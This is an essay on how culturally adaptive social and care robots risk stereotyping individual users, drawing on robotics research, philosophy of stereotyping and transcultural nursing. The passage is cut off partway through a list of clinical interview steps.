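# Robots, cultural norms and the risk of stereotyping individual users

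## Why a robot needs cultural knowledge and how it can misjudge a person

Social robots interact with people through speech, gesture and movement. Engineers have designed them for hospitals, museums, airports, care homes and private houses. Some store information about how people in different cultural groups usually greet, eat, pray or talk, so that they can adapt their behaviour to the user. That information describes groups, and an individual user may differ from the group.

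A care robot meeting an older woman for the first time has to choose whether to wave, bow, hold out a hand or press its palms together. It also has to decide how far from her chair to stop, whether to call her by her first name or a title, and what to talk about. In *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots*, Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) list similar questions that designers face, including whether the robot should avoid or encourage physical contact and whether any part of the house is off limits. They answer all of them with "It depends", because the right choice varies with the person's values, beliefs, customs and way of life. They complained that the assistive robots of the time followed "rigid recipes" that took no account of place, person or culture.

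Tavares de Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra (2026), in *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults*, cite projections that the number of Europeans aged 65 and over will rise from 101 million to nearly 173 million by 2050 while the working-age population shrinks, and they see care robots as a complement to human carers. Hussain, Bhura and colleagues (2026), in *S.E.A.G.R*, want robots in public places to greet visitors according to the customs of the visitors' own countries, because a fixed routine can seem awkward or offensive. Software without a body can also need cultural knowledge. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) presents a test in which a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, plays a newcomer in 1,264 social situations from China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia.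 The model reaches its goal in each situation only if it follows the local norms.

### Why familiar manners help

In a 2005 survey about household robots, 85 per cent of respondents expected a robot to pay attention to what they were doing, and 70 per cent expected it to be polite. In *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots*, Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues (2019) argue that a robot needs some knowledge of culture to do either, since the same gesture can be polite in one place and rude in another. Sticking out the tongue, for example, is disrespectful in the United States but a formal greeting in Tibet.

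Bruno and colleagues reviewed the experiments available in 2017, which also support this view. In one series, participants from the United States and China could take advice from a robot while working on a task. They trusted the robot more, and worked with it more effectively, when it followed the norms of their own culture. In another experiment, Dutch participants met one robot with German manners and one with Japanese manners. The results gave preliminary support to the idea that people accept a robot more readily the closer its manners are to those of their own culture.

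These findings are a good reason to give a robot knowledge of norms, but a weaker reason to look those norms up by nationality. A difference between the average American and the average Chinese participant does not show how much the Americans differed among themselves. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) cites a study by Marchesi and colleagues in which people's individual cultural values were a better predictor than nationality of how far they included a robot socially. So a robot may do well to follow a user's norms and still learn little about them from the user's nationality.

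### Too little knowledge of the person, or too little of the group

Bruno and colleagues (2019) distinguish culture-specific knowledge (what is common in a cultural group) from person-specific knowledge (information about one user). Their work was part of CARESSES, a European-Japanese project on robots for the care of older people. They write that a robot with only culture-specific knowledge is likely to end up with "distorted, stereotyped representations of people". Their example is a robot that assumes all British women have tea at five in the afternoon.

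A robot with only person-specific knowledge avoids that mistake, but either somebody must take the user through "a long and tedious setup phase", or the robot starts work knowing next to nothing and offers a reduced service for an unpredictable time while it learns. A questionnaire that the same researchers wrote for a trial of their software gives some idea of how long the setup could be. It had 122 questions, even though it covered only eating, breakfast, sport, holidays and attitudes to other people. Many intended users are old or disabled people or children, who may need more help than others and be less able to describe what they need.

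The researchers' solution was to let the robot make "educated guesses" from culture-specific knowledge and ask the user to confirm them. The robot would then ask about tea instead of assuming. How much this helps depends on whether the robot asks before it acts, and a script in the 2017 paper by Bruno and colleagues shows it both asking first and acting first. Experts in transcultural nursing, the branch of nursing concerned with culture and care, wrote the script to show a culturally competent robot at work. The user is Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who moved to Britain at the age of 20. The robot asks whether she would prefer to be called "Kyria Maria", Kyria being Greek for Mrs, and she says yes. If the guess had been wrong, she could have said no. But the robot hugs her before it asks this question. Mrs Christou smiles and hugs it back, though a woman who disliked physical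 contact would have had no chance to refuse.

A robot could begin with a neutral greeting and adapt later. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that human staff at a service desk do much the same, saying a standard hello and adjusting once the customer has spoken. But they argue that people can adjust because they read body language and converse flexibly, which robots do poorly, so a robot gains more from a good first guess. This argument weakens as robots get better at conversation. A neutral start also has a problem that better conversation does not remove. Robots often embody assumptions about distance, style of speech and social roles from the setting in which their makers worked, and *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* warns that these can clash with local practice when designers treat them as universal. Even a nod from two metres away follows a particular culture's custom. However,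 a user who finds the nod cold has suffered little, which is a sound reason to prefer it to a hug when the robot has no information about the user.

### What the terms mean

Bruno and colleagues use a definition from transcultural health care, in which *culture* is the shared way of life of a group of people. It includes beliefs, values, language and norms, as well as visible things such as clothing, food and etiquette. Cultures are always changing under this definition, and individuals influence their culture and absorb it to different degrees. Bruno and colleagues add that a nation can have a cultural identity without being uniform.

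A *cultural norm* is a behaviour that members of a group commonly expect of one another in a given situation. *Equanimity in HRI* (2026), a paper on human-robot interaction, gives the example of a robot at a lift, which should let passengers out before it enters, and notes that such social rules do not hold everywhere. Breaking a norm can cause offence, unlike departing from a common habit. Nobody is offended if a British woman skips her tea, but an older Indian woman may well be offended if a robot calls her by her first name. Robots need information about both norms and habits, though a mistake about a habit usually leads to an unwanted offer rather than an insult.

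A *stereotype* is a generalisation about a group that somebody applies to its members. The word is usually pejorative, but in user modelling, the branch of computing concerned with how programs represent their users, it is also a neutral technical term for a set of default assumptions about a type of user. Bruno and colleagues use it more narrowly and critically, to mean the assumption that what is true of most members of a group is true of all of them.

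A *cultural default* is what a robot assumes about a user from group membership until it learns about that person individually. The robot in *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (2021), also from CARESSES, may first assume that an English user would rather talk about tea than coffee, and an Italian user the reverse. It uses these defaults at the first meeting because it lacks knowledge about the person on many subjects.

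*Within-group variation* means the differences among members of the same cultural group. Designers can overlook it even if they never write a stereotype into the system. Many systems learn which robot actions are appropriate from the pooled ratings of many people, and *StARS* (2026) observes that models trained this way may hide real disagreement among the raters. For example, if half the raters want a robot to stop one metre away and the other half want two metres, the average is 1.5 metres, which matches neither preference.

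### Four ways in which a default becomes a rigid rule

Philosophers disagree about whether acting on a generalisation wrongs a person, even when the generalisation is accurate. The practical failures are easier to tell apart, and the distinctions matter because a remedy for one may not fix the others.

*The group is described wrongly.* If a robot's general information about a group is false, it misjudges even typical members. Tavares de Carvalho and colleagues surveyed 235 Portuguese adults, most of them in and around Lisbon, and found that Generation Z reported more fear, discomfort and intimidation about care robots than Generation X and the Baby Boomers. A designer might have assumed the reverse, because young people grew up with digital technology. The sample was not random, and the researchers warn against extending the result to Portugal as a whole. A generation is also not a culture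 in the usual sense, but the survey shows how a plausible belief about a group can be wrong. Better data can correct such errors, though only for a time, since groups change.

*The robot puts the person in the wrong group.* A description of a group may be accurate, but the robot may apply it to somebody it does not fit. Bruno and colleagues found a mild case when they used questionnaire answers from 124 Italians and 35 Germans to test how quickly a program could discover a person's habits, starting from one national description or another. For the Germans who lived in Italy, the Italian description generally worked better than the German one; these respondents tended, for example, not to eat ham and cheese at breakfast. Their nationality, though correctly stated, was the less useful starting point. Mrs Christou, who has lived in Britain for 55 years and is fond of Cypriot forms of address,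 would be harder to place, and it may be a mistake to choose any single group for her.

A robot can misjudge a person even when it has identified the right cultural group and has an accurate description of it, because the individual may not fit the pattern. Italians commonly eat biscuits at breakfast, but Bruno and colleagues remark that this is probably true of many Italians and not of all. More accurate statistics cannot remove the problem. To illustrate how their robot stored such facts, the researchers put the chance that a British person does some sport at 70 per cent. Even if that figure were exactly right, a robot that assumed every British user did some sport would be wrong about three in ten of them.

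The errors also accumulate over many defaults. If 70 per cent of a group share each of ten habits, and the habits are independent of one another, only about 3 per cent of members have all ten (0.7 to the power of ten). Real habits tend to go together, so the true share would usually be higher, but a user who matches the group in every respect is still likely to be rare, and a robot can correct these errors only with knowledge of the person.

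*The assumption is never revised.* The robot has evidence about the user, or could easily get it, but doesn't use it to change the default. The greeting robot of Hussain and colleagues is an example. It reads a visitor's conference badge, finds their nationality in a database and selects a gesture from a table: a bow for Japan, a namaste for India, an invitation to shake hands for Germany, Brazil and the United States, and a nod for France and Nigeria. A camera then estimates from the visitor's face whether they are relaxed, neutral or stressed. This estimate changes the size and duration of the gesture, reducing both to 65 per cent for a stressed visitor, but it doesn't change which gesture the robot makes. If a Japanese visitor would rather shake hands and their face shows it, the robot still bows, but with a smaller movement.

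The designers acknowledge that they have not yet tested the robot on users and that it does not ask people how they wish to be greeted. They suggest that visitors could state a preference when they register. They also propose a version that starts with a neutral greeting and adapts to the person's response.

Revision is the most important single remedy because it can make the first three failures temporary. A robot with a false description, the wrong group or an unusual user can still recover if it detects the mismatch. But often the only evidence of a mismatch is the user's own objection. An older person who accepts the wrong greeting out of politeness, or who finds it hard to explain what she would prefer, gives the robot no sign that it should change.

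## What is wrong with treating a person by a group generalisation

Suppose a robot hands out lunch menus in a care home. Its records list two new residents, Mrs Rao and Mr Sen, as Hindus, and it gives each the vegetarian menu without asking what they eat. Mrs Rao has never eaten meat and is content. Mr Sen grew up in a Bengali family that ate fish most days, and he would have liked the fish. The robot has clearly made a mistake about Mr Sen, but it is less clear whether it has wronged him, or whether it has wronged Mrs Rao, whom it treated in the same way.

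Most of the philosophy on this subject concerns more serious matters, such as racial profiling and discrimination in college admissions. The arguments also apply to the menu because they concern why it might be objectionable to judge someone by a generalisation about a group. The reason could be that the generalisation is false, that the judge ignores other evidence, that the judgement is disrespectful, or that it has bad effects. A designer needs to know which reason applies. Better statistics, for example, would help against false generalisations but would not satisfy a user who objects to being judged by statistics at all.

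### False generalisations and stubborn ones

The philosopher Lawrence Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, argues that all stereotyping is bad, but he defines it narrowly. For him, a stereotype is a false or misleading generalisation about a group, and the person who holds it resists evidence against it. He also holds that a belief about someone is a way of regarding that person, and can be bad even if nobody acts on it. Seeing people through a stereotype hides their individuality and the variety within their group, and makes the group seem more alien than it is. He concludes that even flattering stereotypes are objectionable, though insulting ones are worse.

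To explain what he means by resisting evidence, Blum imagines someone who has learned that people in the American Midwest are unfriendly. This person travels there, finds about as many friendly people as anywhere else, and drops the belief. The belief was an unfounded generalisation but not a stereotype. A stereotyper might fail to notice the friendliness, count each friendly Midwesterner as an exception, or accept the evidence at the time and return to the old belief afterwards. A robot can easily do the last of these. If it fetches the fish when Mr Sen complains, but brings him the vegetarian menu again the next day because it kept no record of the complaint, it resists evidence as much as a stereotyper does, though without prejudice.

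Whether "Hindus are vegetarian" is false depends on what it means. Linguists use the term "generics" for such sentences, which contain no "all" or "most". *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) reviews several theories of them. According to one, some generics are true if at least half the group has the property, and others are true if members have it more often than outsiders do. Generics can also express a norm, a view of what real or good members of the group are like. Suppose 40 per cent of the home's Hindu residents are vegetarian, against 5 per cent of the others. The sentence is then false as a claim about the majority but true as a comparison. If it expresses a norm, it is a view about how Hindus ought to live, and counting what residents eat can't settle whether that view is right.

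Blum would call the sentence misleading. He thinks stereotypes usually imply that at least a large majority of the group has the trait, and a comparison doesn't come close to showing that. So he rejects the common remark that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth".

But a generalisation can be true and still give someone grounds for complaint. In *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, Beeghly argues that philosophers should stop explaining what is wrong with stereotypes by saying they are false. Her 2018 article gives the example of a woman whom others assume to be empathetic because most women are. Even if the statistic is right and she is empathetic, she may object, as Mrs Rao could about her lunch, that nobody has looked at her as an individual.

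Blum has a partial reply, because he treats accurate generalisations as a separate problem with its own rules of proper use. When he wrote, Latino students had the highest drop-out rate of any major ethnic group in the United States. He thinks a teacher should not treat a particular Latino student as likely to drop out, but may watch more closely for signs of trouble and step in sooner. By the same reasoning, the robot could use the generalisation about Hindus to decide to ask Mr Sen about vegetarian food, but not to decide what he eats. This is a good rule for a designer, but it needs a justification from outside Blum's account of stereotypes, since the generalisation here is neither false nor stubbornly held.

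The disagreement is partly about what "stereotype" means. In her earlier article *What is a Stereotype?* (2015), Beeghly defends a descriptive definition, which leaves open whether a given act of stereotyping is wrong. That definition suits the study of robots better, since an engineer can establish that a program applies a group generalisation without first deciding whether doing so is wrong.

### The defence of sound generalisations

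Frederick Schauer, then a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, defended the use of generalisations in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) introduces his view with the example of laws against owning pit bull terriers. Owners had protested against "canine racism", but pit bulls caused 20 of the 28 recorded human deaths by dog bite in the United States between 1983 and 1987, while making up only 1 per cent of American dogs. These figures imply that a pit bull was roughly 250 times as likely as another dog to kill someone. But because pit bulls caused only 20 deaths in five years, nearly all of them killed nobody. A generalisation can therefore support a law and still be wrong about almost every animal the law covers.

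Schauer argues that a sound generalisation need not hold of every member of a group, or even of most, but the group must differ from some wider population. As Blum reports, Schauer thinks it would be misleading to call Swedes honest because 60 per cent of them are, if 60 per cent of all human beings are too. Schauer also holds that judgements which look individual rely on generalisations, and he calls apparently individualised analysis "simply an aggregate of stereotypes" (quoted in Liu and Liang, 2020, *What it means to respect individuality*). Even asking Mr Sen what he eats is useful only because people generally tell the truth about their diets. If every judgement about a person relies on generalisations, then relying on one cannot be wrong in itself.

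Liu and Liang think Schauer overlooks a difference people care about. They imagine a flower seller in Shanghai who wrongly takes Austin, a middle-aged white businessman, and the young Chinese woman near him for a couple. In one version, the seller's company has ten years of research showing that such pairs in that district are usually couples. In another, the seller has overheard Austin say "sweetie" in Chinese, though he was speaking to his daughter on the phone. Liu and Liang expect Austin to object to the guess based on research but forgive the one based on what he said, although both are mistaken and both are based on evidence.

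Schauer could answer that the overheard word is statistical evidence too, since it points to a couple only because people usually speak that way to their partners. Liu and Liang acknowledge this difficulty but respond that respect requires giving priority to evidence about the individual. In one of their examples, 90 per cent of Buddhists in a population have a disease, but a medical examination that is 90 per cent reliable finds that John, a Buddhist, does not. They say we would usually rely on the examination. But if the examination is equally reliable for the sick and the healthy, among 100 such Buddhists it will wrongly clear 9 of the 90 who are ill and correctly clear 9 of the 10 who are well. John's chance of being ill is therefore still one in two, and a careful doctor would test him again. The example is a reason to look for more evidence about John, but only a weak reason to set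 the group statistic aside.

Blum accepts Schauer's argument that it can be rational to make all airline pilots retire at 60, even though some older pilots fly as well as younger ones. A fixed rule like this makes sense if assessing individuals is difficult and a mistake could be fatal. Neither condition applies to lunch, and the robot can find out what Mr Sen eats by asking one question. One can therefore accept everything Schauer says about generalisations and still think the robot should have asked.

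### What it means to treat someone as an individual

In *"We Are All Different"* (2011), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen examines the idea that people have a right to be treated as individuals. He defines this as treatment informed by all the relevant information, statistical or not, that is reasonably available. A fact about someone's group is often relevant, so using it does not by itself violate the right, but ignoring other available evidence can. He does not think even this is inherently wrong. According to Beeghly, he holds that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. By his definition, the robot failed to treat either resident as an individual, since it could have asked them both. But only Mr Sen went without the lunch he wanted, so only he has much of a complaint about harm.

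Beeghly objects that this definition cannot explain why the failure matters morally. By this definition, someone who ignores available information about a cup in her cupboard fails to treat the cup as an individual, but nobody thinks she has wronged it. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, quote a similar complaint from the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, who says the definition turns a particular way of wronging people into a general duty of "epistemic conscientiousness", or care with evidence. Lippert-Rasmussen can accept much of this. If the wrong lies in the harm, his definition only has to describe a kind of treatment, and the effects on Mr Sen can explain why it is bad.

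A robot designer would also want to know when information counts as reasonably available. Liu and Liang say that this depends on the cost of obtaining it and on how much the belief affects the person. They illustrate the cost with a vaccine that causes severe discomfort to the few people who are already immune to a deadly virus. A simple test could identify those people, but many others would die while the testing went on, so the information is not reasonably available. If the vaccine would kill the immune, there is a much stronger reason to test first. Liu and Liang turn this into a measure, by which a judgement respects someone's individuality to an appropriate degree if

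Σ O(e) × C(e) > Σ NO(e′) × I(y) / C(e′)

On the left, O(e) is how strongly each piece of evidence that the judge considered supports the belief, and C(e) is the effort it took to obtain. On the right, NO(e′) is how strongly each neglected piece would have counted against the belief, I(y) is the belief's impact on the person, and C(e′) is the effort the neglected evidence would have taken to obtain. In Mr Sen's case the neglected evidence is his own answer, which would have counted decisively against the robot's belief and taken almost no effort to obtain, so the right-hand side is very large and the robot fails.

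The measure gives an odd result for Mrs Rao. Her answer would have supported the robot's belief, so the robot neglected no evidence against that belief. The right-hand side is therefore zero, and the robot passes. It followed the same procedure with both residents, and the verdicts differ only because it happened to be right about one of them. Anyone who thinks the robot had a duty to ask both residents the same question would have to replace NO(e′) with an advance estimate of how likely the answer was to count against the belief. A programmer would need this estimate anyway, since the robot must decide whether to ask before it knows the answer.

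Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), gives a different account of treating someone as an individual. He starts from the premise that people are individuals in a morally important sense because they are autonomous, that is, able to shape their own lives through their choices. He takes respecting something to mean regarding it in a way that fits its value. He infers that anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of that person's choices, and must leave room for the person to choose differently in future. The judge need not ignore group membership, and a generalisation becomes disrespectful only when it displaces evidence of how the person has shaped their own life. One of his examples is of bar examiners who reject an applicant for a criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation.

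On this account, whether the robot treated Mr Sen disrespectfully depends on what it knew about him. If he had ordered fish every day for a week and the robot still gave him the vegetarian menu, that would be disrespectful because it ignored his choices. If it was his first day, he was asleep and the kitchen needed an answer, guessing from his religion would not be disrespectful.

Eidelson goes further and argues that respect can require attention to a person's group. University teachers are more likely to reply to white men who ask them for mentoring. A student who is not a white man therefore needs more initiative to build the same record of mentors, and an admissions committee that ignores race and sex will misjudge that record. Similarly, a nurse or robot in the care home that knows nothing about Hindu fasting might think a resident who leaves lunch untouched has lost their appetite.

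Beeghly gives the hardest case for Eidelson. A man on a bus passes a crowd of gay protesters and thinks of them as degenerates who have freely chosen to act on bad desires. He cannot get off to learn about them, and he grew up in a sect that kept other views from him. He neither ignores available evidence of their choices nor denies that they can choose, so by Eidelson's conditions he may have treated them as individuals. Yet he has plainly wronged them. Eidelson can reply that he never meant to explain every wrong this way. As Beeghly notes, he thinks discrimination can also be wrong because it is harmful, or because it is disrespectful in some other way.

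Beeghly uses this case to ask whether failing to treat people as individuals explains why stereotyping is wrong. She requires an explanation to identify which cases are wrong and why. If judging by group membership is always wrong, then a lost five-year-old does wrong when she expects someone in uniform at a supermarket to help her. Narrower definitions avoid that absurd result, but they excuse the man on the bus and do not explain why people deserve a consideration that cups do not. Beeghly concludes that the complaint "you did not treat me as an individual" has force only in some cases, and only when a more basic value such as respect supports it.

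The flower seller with the research is the best case against Beeghly. The seller shows no contempt for Austin and does him no harm, so the objections Beeghly regards as more basic don't seem to apply, yet Liu and Liang expect Austin to mind. But they offer no evidence that people in his position would mind, and Beeghly could say that if he does, he is asking for respect. Her view seems the most useful for the menu because it directs attention to what the robot did to each resident. If this was a single lunch, the robot did very little to Mrs Rao.

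### When ignoring culture is the mistake

Despite these arguments, a robot that knows nothing about its users' cultures may not be the safest kind. In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that people form their sense of who they are in dialogue with others, so a demeaning picture of them, or a failure to acknowledge them, can do real damage. He also takes seriously the charge that institutions claiming to be blind to differences often reflect the majority's culture. He concludes that people need recognition and can be wronged by not receiving it.

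A robot that ignored religion would bring every resident the ordinary menu, but that menu, like a supposedly neutral greeting, follows a particular culture's custom. If it is beef stew, with a vegetarian dish for those who ask, Mrs Rao has to make a special request every day to eat her normal diet.

Kwame Anthony Appiah, replying to Taylor in 1994, warned that recognition can itself constrain people. He argues that collective identities supply scripts, or ideas about how a proper member of the group lives, which people use to shape their own lives. Those who seek respect for a despised identity will want to replace demeaning scripts with positive ones. But positive scripts also create expectations, and if they are strict enough, members who want to live differently have exchanged one set of demands for another. Appiah agrees that people need shared scripts to build a life, but he objects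 to scripts that leave too little room to depart from them.

Taylor's point and Appiah's are compatible in the care home. Kitchen staff can plan for vegetarians, and the robot can have the information that many Hindus are vegetarian, without anyone concluding that Mr Sen is. More detailed knowledge would also help. Blum describes a Black man of Caribbean origin whose colleague does not realise that African Americans and Afro-Caribbeans differ. He may feel that she has failed to acknowledge him as a member of his group, which is different from failing to see him as an individual. Mr Sen might likewise be glad of a robot that had information about Bengali cooking, though it would still have to find out whether he liked fish.

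Munch and Knudsen add that people make some choices as a group. They distinguish groups that can act, because their members share intentions, from social categories such as race or sex, which cannot. A couple who have agreed to keep a vegetarian room in the care home would be a small group that can act. Offering one of them chicken because he used to order it would ignore what he now does as part of that couple. "Hindu" in a database is closer to a social category, and is not evidence of any such agreement.

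### Four kinds of harm

The most obvious harm is error. Its seriousness depends on what the robot does with the mistaken belief. A wrong menu, for example, is easy to replace. Flattering generalisations can cause errors that are harder to notice. Blum gives the example of struggling Asian American students whose teachers overlook them because they expect Asian Americans to do well. A robot that assumed its Japanese users were good with technology might skip an explanation that one of them needed. Error need not involve disrespect. The flower seller who misheard Austin's phone call was as wrong as the others but gave him no reason for offence.

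Mrs Rao can complain of disrespect even if the robot made no error. Eidelson points out that respect is partly a matter of social convention, and that conventions can give an act a meaning whatever its motive. A robot's act may therefore be disrespectful even though a robot of this kind has no attitude towards anyone. A user may reasonably take offence at such an act and hold the designers responsible. Thomsen discusses Lippert-Rasmussen's objection to accounts of this type, which is that disrespectful discrimination seems intuitively no worse than respectful discrimination. If that is right, a machine's lack of contempt does little to excuse what it does.

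Disrespect of this sort may take time to develop. In another of Blum's examples, Mary does not stereotype Japanese people, and her picture of them is accurate and varied. But she constantly mentions that her acquaintance Noriko is Japanese and gives too little weight to her also being a lawyer, a daughter and a would-be politician. Noriko feels that Mary does not see her as an individual. A companion robot that mentioned Hindu festivals in every conversation with Mrs Rao would be making the same mistake, even if everything it said were true and she enjoyed the first few mentions.

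Following Appiah's argument, we should expect the harm to be pressure to conform. *An Account of Normative Stereotyping* describes stereotypes that prescribe what legitimate members of a group ought to be like, and traces a form of discrimination to them. "Hindus are vegetarian" can easily become such a stereotype. If the robot announces the vegetarian menu as the Hindu one in front of other Hindu residents, Mr Sen may find it awkward to ask for fish. He might accept the menu, and the robot might then record his acceptance as evidence that he is vegetarian, so its original guess would seem correct. How often this would happen is unknown, but a designer can guard against it by having the robot learn preferences only from what users choose freely, and not from what they merely fail to refuse.

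Reinforcement affects people other than the user. Residents and staff who see the robot give Hindus the vegetarian menu every day may come to believe more firmly that Hindus don't eat meat. Blum asserts that expressing a stereotype helps to perpetuate it in society, even if the speaker doesn't believe it, but he gives no measurements of this effect. He does cite studies showing that some stereotypes are widespread and that their content changes. In a 1991 survey, 52 per cent of white Americans were willing to describe Black people as aggressive or violent. The trait that people most often attributed to Black Americans was "superstitious" in a 1933 study and "athletic" in a 1995 study. "Athletic" had not appeared in the 1933 study at all.

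Blum argues that such widely shared images must come mainly from the surrounding culture, because people's separate experiences of a group would have produced more varied ones. This inference is reasonable, but it does not establish how much any single source contributes, and the claim that a robot's menus would strengthen a stereotype remains a conjecture. The menus could even weaken the stereotype if other residents saw Mr Sen send back the vegetarian menu and eat fish. To find out, researchers would have to measure what onlookers believed about Hindus before and after watching the robot, and compare any change with that among people who had watched a robot ask every resident the same question about food.

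## How nursing dealt with the same problem

Nurses met this problem before robot designers did. A nurse who has learned that many Hindus are vegetarian may serve one Hindu patient better but misjudge another who eats meat. By the 1990s, people in health care were arguing about how to teach such facts and whether teaching them was enough. Robotics borrowed its vocabulary from that argument. *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) takes its definition of cultural competence from transcultural nursing. One of the paper's co-authors, Irena Papadopoulos, had helped to develop the nursing model behind that definition.

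### Leininger and the study of care

Madeleine Leininger, an American nurse and anthropologist, founded transcultural nursing. In the 1960s she studied how the Gadsup Akuna people of New Guinea cared for one another, and tried to understand that care as they did. *Ethnonursing* (McFarland, Mixer and colleagues, 2012) describes this work as the model for later studies in her field. She aimed for "culturally congruent" care, which fits people's way of life and supports their health or a dignified death.

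Leininger proposed three ways for a nurse to respond to a patient's customs. *Perspectives of Refugees from Ukraine on Cultural Identity and Health Care Experiences* (2025) explains that the nurse can help preserve a practice, adapt it so that care is safe, or help the patient change it to improve their health. Suppose Mrs Rao has diabetes and fasts on certain days. The nurse could leave the fast alone, reschedule Mrs Rao's tablets around it, or work out a less strict fast with her. Knowing that some Hindus fast would help the nurse raise the subject, but the choice depends on Mrs Rao's health and on what the fast means to her.

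Studies in this tradition produced fairly detailed knowledge about groups. McFarland found that Anglo-American and African American residents of the same retirement home all valued care from their families and churches. But the Anglo-Americans counted mainly their spouses and children as family, while the African Americans also included fellow church members, who did their banking and laundry and drove them to appointments. A nurse who knew this might ask residents whom they count as family before deciding who may visit.

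In a later textbook chapter, *The Theory of Culture Care Diversity and Universality*, McFarland (2018) reports that such studies have found more shared themes than differences across cultures. Leininger suggested this was because differences may be harder to see in what people tell researchers. That may be so, but the simpler explanation is that much of what people want from a carer is about the same everywhere, and a robot could provide that part without cultural information.

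### Awareness, knowledge, sensitivity, competence

In 1998, Papadopoulos, Tilki and Taylor published the nursing model that was later used in robotics. It has four parts, and the first, *cultural awareness*, concerns the nurse herself. *Developing tools to promote culturally competent compassion, courage, and intercultural communication* (Papadopoulos, Shea and colleagues, 2016) defines it as how aware we are of our own cultural background and identity. It is meant to guard against ethnocentricity, the habit of judging other people by the standards of one's own culture. A British nurse who is annoyed to find eight relatives around a bed might realise that her idea of a proper visit also comes from her culture.

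*Cultural knowledge* comes from subjects such as anthropology, sociology and medicine, and from meaningful contact with people of other ethnic groups. It covers their health beliefs and behaviour and the problems they face, so it is much broader than a list of habits. Middlesex University's *Intercultural Education of Nurses in Europe* adds the causes of health inequalities and the remedies for them.

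*Cultural sensitivity* concerns the relationship between nurse and patient, which should involve trust, respect and negotiation. Papadopoulos says that nurses who don't treat patients as "true partners" risk using their power oppressively. *Cultural competence* is the ability to apply the other three when assessing a patient, making a diagnosis and giving care. Nurses never finish acquiring it, because they keep learning.

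Bruno and colleagues carried these definitions into robotics almost word for word. Knowledge is the easiest part to transfer, since engineers can put it in a database. Awareness, which for the nurses meant examining their own cultural identity, does not transfer at all, because a robot did not grow up anywhere and has no such identity to examine. In the script about Mrs Christou, the entries labelled "cultural awareness" record that she values Cypriot customs and names the robot after her mother. These facts are useful, but they are knowledge about one person rather than the self-examination the nurses meant.

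That is a loss, because a robot cannot examine the assumptions it inherits from its makers. Someone on the design team has to examine them, and keep doing so after the robot is in use.

Sensitivity partly transfers to robots. In another script, the user is Mrs Yamada, a 75-year-old who performed the tea ceremony in Kobe for 40 years. The robot avoids direct questions, checks her face before continuing, and encourages her when she is nervous about making a video call. A robot can do all of this without feeling compassion. It can also give a patient a real chance to refuse, which is much of the purpose of partnership.

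Papadopoulos later devised ADORE, a procedure for robots that is summarised in *Developing, delivering, and evaluating an online course on socially assistive robots* (Papadopoulos and Lazzarino, 2024). The robot assesses the person's culture, does something on that basis, observes the result, revises its action if necessary and evaluates the outcome. This routine lets the robot correct itself, which partly makes up for its lack of self-awareness. But the robot still acts before it observes the result, as the robot in the script did when it hugged Mrs Christou.

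### Lists of traits

Cultural competence became prominent in the United States in the 1980s. Teachers often assumed that clinicians had trouble with patients from other groups because they lacked information about those groups, and that supplying it would solve the problem. According to *The CARE (Curiosity, Attentiveness, Respect and Responsiveness, and Embodiment) Model* (2023), the main criticism of this approach is that its early definitions treated cultures as uniform and unchanging.

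In *Anthropology in the Clinic*, Kleinman and Benson (2006) complained that medicine treats culture as more or less the same thing as ethnicity, nationality and language, so that cultural competence becomes a list of dos and don'ts for each kind of patient. They give the example "Chinese eat pork, Jews don't," and point out that millions of Chinese people are vegetarians or Muslims and that the paper's corresponding author is a Jew who loves pork. People in the same ethnic group also differ by age, gender, class, religion, politics and personality.

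Their best-known case involves a different mistake. A paediatrician in California asked a medical anthropologist for help with a Mexican father who was not bringing his four-year-old son to the clinic regularly. Father and son both had HIV, and the boy's mother had died of AIDS a year earlier. The clinicians assumed the father had a radically different cultural understanding of the illness. The anthropologist talked to him and found he understood HIV and its treatment almost completely, largely because of a local organisation for Mexican-American patients. He was a very badly paid bus driver who often worked late at night and had no time to come as often as the doctors asked.

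These clinicians' mistake was to decide that the problem was cultural. Better information about Mexican health beliefs would not have helped them, because the man's beliefs were not the reason he missed appointments. A robot with information about Hindu fasting may make the same mistake and attribute an untouched lunch to a fast when the resident has toothache.

The robot scripts already show this habit in a mild form. When Mrs Yamada says she doesn't know how to make a video call and asks for a manual, a note beside her words describes Japan as "one of the most uncertainty avoiding countries on earth". When Mrs Smith, an Englishwoman with diabetes, says it is time for her tablets, the note is that the United Kingdom "has a pragmatic orientation". People of any nationality might want instructions for an unfamiliar device or take their tablets on time. The notes do no damage here because the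 robot responds to what each woman says, but they use nationality to account for behaviour the women have already explained.

*Cultural Humility Versus Cultural Competence* (Tervalon and Murray-García, 1998) describes a Latina woman who lay moaning a few hours after surgery. A Latino doctor remarked to the patient's nurse, who was African American, that the woman seemed to be in a great deal of pain. The nurse dismissed this because she had taken a course in cross-cultural medicine and "knew" that Hispanic patients over-express their pain.

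Because the nurse believed that Hispanic patients exaggerate their pain, she could discount the moaning. If she had believed only that they feel little pain, the moaning would have counted against her belief. Generalisations about how a group expresses itself are therefore especially risky, since they change how a carer reads the evidence that could correct them. Bruno and colleagues want robots to use cultural knowledge to interpret facial expressions and other sensor data. This could prevent some misunderstandings, for instance when a user smiles out of embarrassment. It could also lead a robot to make the nurse's mistake, and the user's protests might not correct it.

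### Kleinman and Benson's interview

Kleinman and Benson wanted clinicians to work more like ethnographers, the anthropologists who describe life in a place from the point of view of the people there. They revised an outline from the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis into a short, six-step version of ethnography.

1. Ask about the patient's ethnic identity, and whether it is an important part of their sense of self.
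2. Find out what is at stake for the patient and family, such as a relationship, money, a religious commitment or life itself.
3. Ask for the patient's own account of the illness, including what they call it, what they think caused it, how serious it is, and what they most fear about it and about the treatment.
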